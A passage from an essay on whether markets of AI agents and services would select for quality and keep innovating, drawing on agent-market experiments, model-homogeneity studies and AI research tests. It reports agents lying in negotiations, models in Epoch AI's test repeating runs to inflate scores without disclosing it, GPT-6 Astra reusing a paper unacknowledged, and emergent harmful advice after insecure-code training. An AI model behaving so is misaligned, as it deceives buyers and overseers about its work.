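The clearest result is for verification. The arithmetic market with fines checked every answer, and accuracy rose to 94 per cent, but checking was perfect and free, which it rarely is. Chiu and colleagues found that paying agents according to the quality of their work raised average client satisfaction from 0.31 to 0.66 on their scale, but this also depended on the true quality being available in the simulation. Diagon's buyers had to judge quality for themselves, and often did so badly. Chiu and colleagues suspect that cheap verification would make reputation unnecessary and push agents towards competing on price alone, but they have not tested this.

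The main experiments in both Diagon and Chiu and colleagues used reputation systems throughout, so they offer no comparison with a market that lacked one. In Diagon, agents that had paid their contractors more fully tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), and agents formed repeated partnerships far more often than chance would predict. This fits the idea that a good reputation is profitable, although richer agents may just be better able to pay in full. When agents were told which model family they were dealing with, trade between families collapsed, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected.

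More competition did not help either. Diagon normally replaced one of its 25 agents every six rounds, or at most four in 24 rounds. In a harsher version that replaced three agents every three rounds, up to 24 in all, both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. That version changed several things at once, so the cause is unclear. An agent that expects to disappear soon has little reason to build a reputation, and replacing agents also loses what they have learned about one another.

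Telling agents to be honest had mixed results. Even when advised to be honest, Ying's agents lied in about 40 per cent of their turns. Diagon's honest agents did not consistently settle payments more smoothly than others.

None of these experiments tested legal liability. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question and note that the law seldom holds people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, which may describe many owners of AI agents. Each agent could be registered to a person or company that answers for it, or agents could hold assets that a court could seize. Suppose a bidder gains $3,000 by lying about a deadline and buyers prove the lie one time in four. The lie is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds $12,000, so seizing the assets of an agent with only $1,000 and no owner answerable for it would not be enough to deter the lie.

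Regulators would also need to know which systems to watch. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a measurable test of whether a deployed system has begun to meet the conditions for evolution, since the line between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce without one.

The remedy that follows most directly from Lande and Arnold's equation is to put a price on side effects. Pilgrim and colleagues leave a market that prices both tokens and accuracy for later work, but their figures can be used to estimate when accuracy would be favored. Suppose the final averages from their two markets describe two types of agent, customers pay *V* for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and agents pay 1 per token. The careful type then earns 0.94*V* − 443 per answer and the quick type earns 0.10*V* − 160. The careful type does better if *V* is more than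 about 337 and makes a profit if *V* is more than about 471. If *V* is below about 337, the quick type loses less money and lasts longer.

This works only if somebody knows which side effect to price. Pilgrim and colleagues chose their task because the link between writing out the steps and getting sums right was already well known. Other links have come as a surprise. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it then began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Hadfield and Koh mention that it suggested hiring an assassin to a user having trouble with their spouse, which it had not done before the training. A company buying cheap code would have had no reason to test the model's advice on other subjects.

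## Whether a market of AI services would keep innovating

Customers can only spread AI services that somebody has already built. To ask whether a market would keep producing new ones, we can use the formal definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

### A test for open-endedness

A system produces a series of things, such as loaves or computer programs. An observer who has seen everything up to time *t* predicts what will appear at a later time *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for how wrong the prediction is, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ for which

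E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, an observer who stops learning will always find something further ahead that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for every *T* and any two earlier times *t* < *t*′,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable. Learnable means that seeing more of the past always makes the future easier to predict.

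Suppose a bakery brings out a new loaf every week, and a customer's error in guessing a future loaf equals the number of weeks until it appears. After week 10 she is wrong by 1 about the loaf of week 11 and by 10 about the loaf of week 20, so the bakery is novel. If she keeps watching until week 15, her error about week 20 falls to 5, so it is also learnable. Loaves chosen by dice are not novel in this sense, because once she knows the odds, next year's loaf is no harder to guess than next week's. A shop that changes hands every week is not learnable if each owner's menu is unrelated to the last, because old menus don't help her guess the next one.

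Schumpeter's circular flow fails the test too, since last year's goods predict those of every later year. Modern economies have passed it so far. Someone who knew every product on sale in 1900 could have guessed the goods of 1905 better than those of 2005, and records up to 2000 would have made the goods of 2005 much easier to guess. Hughes and colleagues note that this depends on people compressing what they know into a form that a society can remember. If AI services produced things that nobody could understand, the market would stop being open-ended for human observers.

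### The cost of new ideas

The test leaves out how much research each innovation takes. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. In Aghion and Howitt's formula, growth is λ*n* × ln(γ), so if λ halves, the number of researchers, *n*, has to double to keep growth steady.

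Martin Weitzman was more hopeful about the supply of ideas in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). If new ideas come from pairing old ones, *N* ideas allow *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If one pair in a hundred works, those hundred ideas produce about 50 more, and the resulting 150 allow 11,175 pairs. There are soon more pairs than anyone can test, so Weitzman thought growth would eventually depend on how much effort people could put into testing them.

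Both accounts can be right, since many combinations may remain untried even as a smaller share of attempts finds a good one. AI services could make attempts much cheaper, but that helps only if the services try different things and somebody can tell which ones worked.

### What could stop a market

Suppose twenty AI services each offer bakeries a new recipe every week. Innovation would slow down if all twenty proposed the same recipe, or if the bakeries couldn't recognise a better one. It would also slow if the profit from a good recipe went to someone who had contributed nothing, or if a newcomer with a different recipe couldn't find a customer. Even without these problems, the bakeries would eventually sell the best bread their customers could want, and improvement would end unless customers began to want something new.

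These conditions overlap with those that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley listed in 2014 for artificial evolution, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. In an open-ended process, individuals must meet some minimum standard to reproduce, and their evolution must create new ways of meeting it. In a market, the minimum is covering costs. A new product therefore has to give others new ways to earn a living, as the car did for petrol stations, and not just displace an old product.

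### Whether the models differ

Selection needs variation, and firms that use the same few models may get the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of responses on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family gave identical mottos when asked for one for a page about success and wealth.

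Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains after the correction.

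Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The answers that gave a single metaphor varied less than if they had been split evenly between two ideas.

Suppose the nine bakers in Hayek's contest, who each spent €2,000 developing a loaf, had all asked such models for recipes and got only two different ones. The best of two loaves is worth two thirds of the maximum, or about €67,000, compared with €90,000 for the best of nine. After the bakers' €18,000 in costs, the town is left with about €49,000, barely more than the €48,000 it would net from one loaf chosen at random.

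Time is an unfavourable example because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study compares the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three requests but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

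Instructions can make models repeat the same idea less often. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid clichés or to act as a startling poet, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will give a market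 less of the variety it needs.

### Original work by AI

AI systems that give similar answers to everyday requests might still produce something original when they try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

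*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another study, in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Yet AI produced important original mathematics in the same year. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas. In December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settled another old problem, about whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces always leave some smaller space unchanged. Claude constructed a counterexample.

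Part of the difference may be that a proof can be checked step by step, whereas a new training method needs expensive experiments with noisy results. In the mathematical cases, people had also already chosen the problem and knew that a solution would matter. Such results are new and learnable for human observers, but they don't show whether AI would find worthwhile questions by itself.

AI can also speed up research without doing all of it. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Epoch AI's agents worked alone, while Anthropic's worked alongside researchers who could choose the problems and reject bad results.

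### Whether buyers can recognise something better

A new service spreads only if buyers notice that it is better, and many companies now use one model to judge the work of others. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a model's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts their wrong answers when they match its own, and underrates more accurate ones, because it marks down their correct answers when its own are wrong.

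Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts a service's answer when it matches its own. An old service answers 60 of those 80 correctly and gets the other 40 questions wrong, so both are wrong on 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those 20, the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and gives the old service a score of 72. A new service that answers all 100 questions correctly scores only 80. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 8, and a buyer might reasonably decide that the new service isn't worth a higher price.

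Sellers can also exploit random variation in test scores. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised this would inflate their scores, and that neither explained it properly in its write-up. If chance typically moves a score up or down by about 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, even if the method does nothing.

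The problem extends to prices when AI agents do the shopping. Hadfield and Koh explain that an agent may not choose what its owner wants, and that prices then stop reflecting what people want unless the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out. If 1,000 agents each misjudge an olive loaf's value to their owners by about €1 in random directions, the average error is about 3 cents. If they all run on models that overvalue it by 50 cents, the average stays at 50 cents however many agents there are. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured make the second case a real worry.

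Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search for partners on people's behalf. Each stand-in can consider an unlimited number of candidates but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their stand-ins. A new product resembles a partner with many traits, so a wider search may not make up for misunderstanding what somebody wants.

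### Whether rewards reach the contributor

Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business keep only a small share of the benefit they create. AI services may find it even harder to get paid for ideas. In Baum's Hayek machine, each program bought the problem from the one before it, so payment went back along the chain. That worked because a program couldn't use the previous program's progress without buying it. But anyone who sees a recipe or a training method can use it without paying.

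After Epoch AI set up its test, newer models came out whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but its write-up did not mention the paper. A market that paid for the result would have rewarded Astra and given the researchers nothing. Companies can likewise train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, gaining some of the large model's abilities without paying for the original research.

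### Entry and turnover

Newcomers can easily enter the market for language models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The numbers below count everyone who had ever appeared there.

| | Around the start of 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 253 | 651 |
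| Companies making models | 43 | 85 |
| Companies running models for customers | 27 | 90 |

Most of the growth came from open-weight models. Only 10 of the 85 makers kept their models closed, and no new maker of closed models had appeared since April. Newcomers could therefore easily enter the market by running or adapting someone else's model, but could rarely enter by selling exclusive access to a new one.

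The market leader changed often in 2025, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding the largest share at some point. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had existed in February. This was rapid creative destruction, although much of it consisted of companies replacing their own products. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet, for instance, mainly took customers from older versions.

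Imitators catch up quickly with new AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. In December, the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap on general benchmarks at about three months. Suppose a model costs €500 million to develop and earns €100 million a month above its running costs until a free equivalent arrives. The developer recovers its costs with a six-month lead, which earns €600 million, but not with a three-month lead, which earns only €300 million.

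So far, imitation has not driven customers away from closed models. Open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same benchmark results, yet they accounted for only about 25 per cent of use in December 2025, down from 45 per cent in August. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that buyers worry about support and privacy. Tabarrok (2026) adds in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier companies are making any given level of performance much cheaper, so imitators are competing against falling prices.

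These figures come from a marketplace used mainly by app developers and young companies, so the shares may differ elsewhere. They also include little information about newcomers who build services on top of the models.

### New uses or cheaper supply

A market can be full of new products and still do the same things as before. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered three quarters of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents each. That is roughly a 750-fold fall, while a rate of 13-fold a year would have given less than 50-fold.

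These figures are remarkable for the supply of a known ability, but a fixed score can't show whether anyone has found a new use for it.

Buyers put the savings into better models. On OpenRouter, the average price per unit of text stayed roughly the same during 2025, while the typical benchmark score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. In the short run, a 10 per cent price cut raised use by only a little more than 10 per cent, so lower prices barely changed total spending. But by one estimate that Demirer and colleagues cite, companies' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, so something other than lower prices must have caused the increase.

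MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of rival companies' models. A company can therefore lose market share without losing sales. If customers buy 100 units of text, 50 of them from Anthropic, and a newcomer adds 50 units of new demand, Anthropic's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent although it still sells 50 units. The newcomer's customers may have found a new use for AI, or they may be doing more of an old one.

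Most of the evidence suggests that people use AI services for known purposes. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter, and role-play and general technology questions for about 15 per cent each. However, OpenRouter sorts requests into set categories such as law, marketing and translation, so a use that nobody had thought of when choosing the categories would not show up in the data. In a 2026 journal version of the study, quoted in the blog post *KI ist anders*, the economists wrote that outside a few industries, applications that turn the models into usable products "remain in their infancy".

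Businesses also use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses an American census survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 18 per cent of firms used AI for at least one business function. Of those, 57 per cent used it for three functions or fewer.

The one clear example of a new niche is the business of running other people's models, which open-weight models created. By December 2025, 90 companies were in this business or doing the same with closed models. They compete on speed and reliability as well as price, and OpenRouter makes money by helping customers choose among them. This is the process that Soros and Stanley required, in which one newcomer gives others a new way to cover their costs. But it still falls well short of creating a new want among end users.

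### A market or a search for the highest score

Researchers also use AI to evolve programs without any market. One program generates variations, another scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found new mathematical results this way. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that improved part of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The AI's version performed over 15 per cent better than the best human versions, although expert engineers said it used a similar strategy and carried it out better.

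Such a search needs a score chosen beforehand, and it can stop when little is left to gain. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned from 25 billion variations of simulated tasks. Observers would have seen surprising new skills for about a month, after which they became rarer because the tasks were not rich enough and AdA's neural network was too small. The Hayek machine got stuck for other reasons, but it too could only get better at the puzzles it was given.

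The value customers place on a product can change when other products are invented. Half-baked loaves were worth little to most households before they had freezers. Once they did, bakers had a new product to improve, and shops had a reason to stock it. The freezer changed which breads were worth making, and bakers could not have caused that change by trying more kinds of bread. If each invention changes what people want, there may be no best product for the market to settle on.

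This difference could disappear if AI agents did most of the buying. An agent that shops from a fixed list of its owner's preferences gives sellers a fixed target, and they will get better at meeting it. But people often learn what they want by trying something they would not have asked for. An agent that rejects everything outside the list would save its owner from bad bread, but it would also reject new kinds the owner might like, such as olive bread when it was first sold.

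### Designing a market for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider how people might design such markets before they form by accident. They call a set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". People can create one deliberately, or it can emerge spontaneously. It is more or less permeable depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect that, without intervention, a large and highly permeable one will emerge.

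Their main reason for a less permeable boundary is speed. In 2010, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash", in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Agents that negotiate faster than people can react might cause similar failures in other markets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crisis among agents would not immediately spread to the rest of the economy. Setting the boundary would take collective action, because agents could avoid a single company's rules by trading wherever the rules were looser.

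Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions to settle conflicts between users. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. Staying elsewhere would mean a loss of comfort worth 30 units of the agents' currency to the first user and 50 to the second. If the second user pays the first 40 to give up the room, both are 10 units better off than if the first had taken it. However, more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals, so people with cheaper ones might lose out repeatedly.

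This allocates a room that already exists. Their proposal for science bears more directly on innovation. Research agents working for different organisations would pay one another for data, equipment and experiments, and rewards would be divided according to a shared record of who had contributed what. That would address the problem of Astra's unacknowledged source, provided that agents reported their sources honestly or somebody could trace them, since a record of transactions can't by itself show where an idea came from.

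Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "mission economies", in which markets direct agents and computing power towards a goal that society has chosen. A mission to develop a cheaper battery could pay for work that private buyers undervalue because much of the benefit goes to others. In Hayek's terms, this would be an economy with one ranking of ends rather than a market order. Such a mission could be very effective at finding the battery, but someone would still have to notice what people wanted next.

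The sandbox's boundary involves a similar trade-off. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and businesses outside it. Those people are also the source of new wants. Slowing payments across the boundary during a panic might do little harm to innovation, but keeping out unusual requests or unknown sellers would leave the agents trading what they already had.
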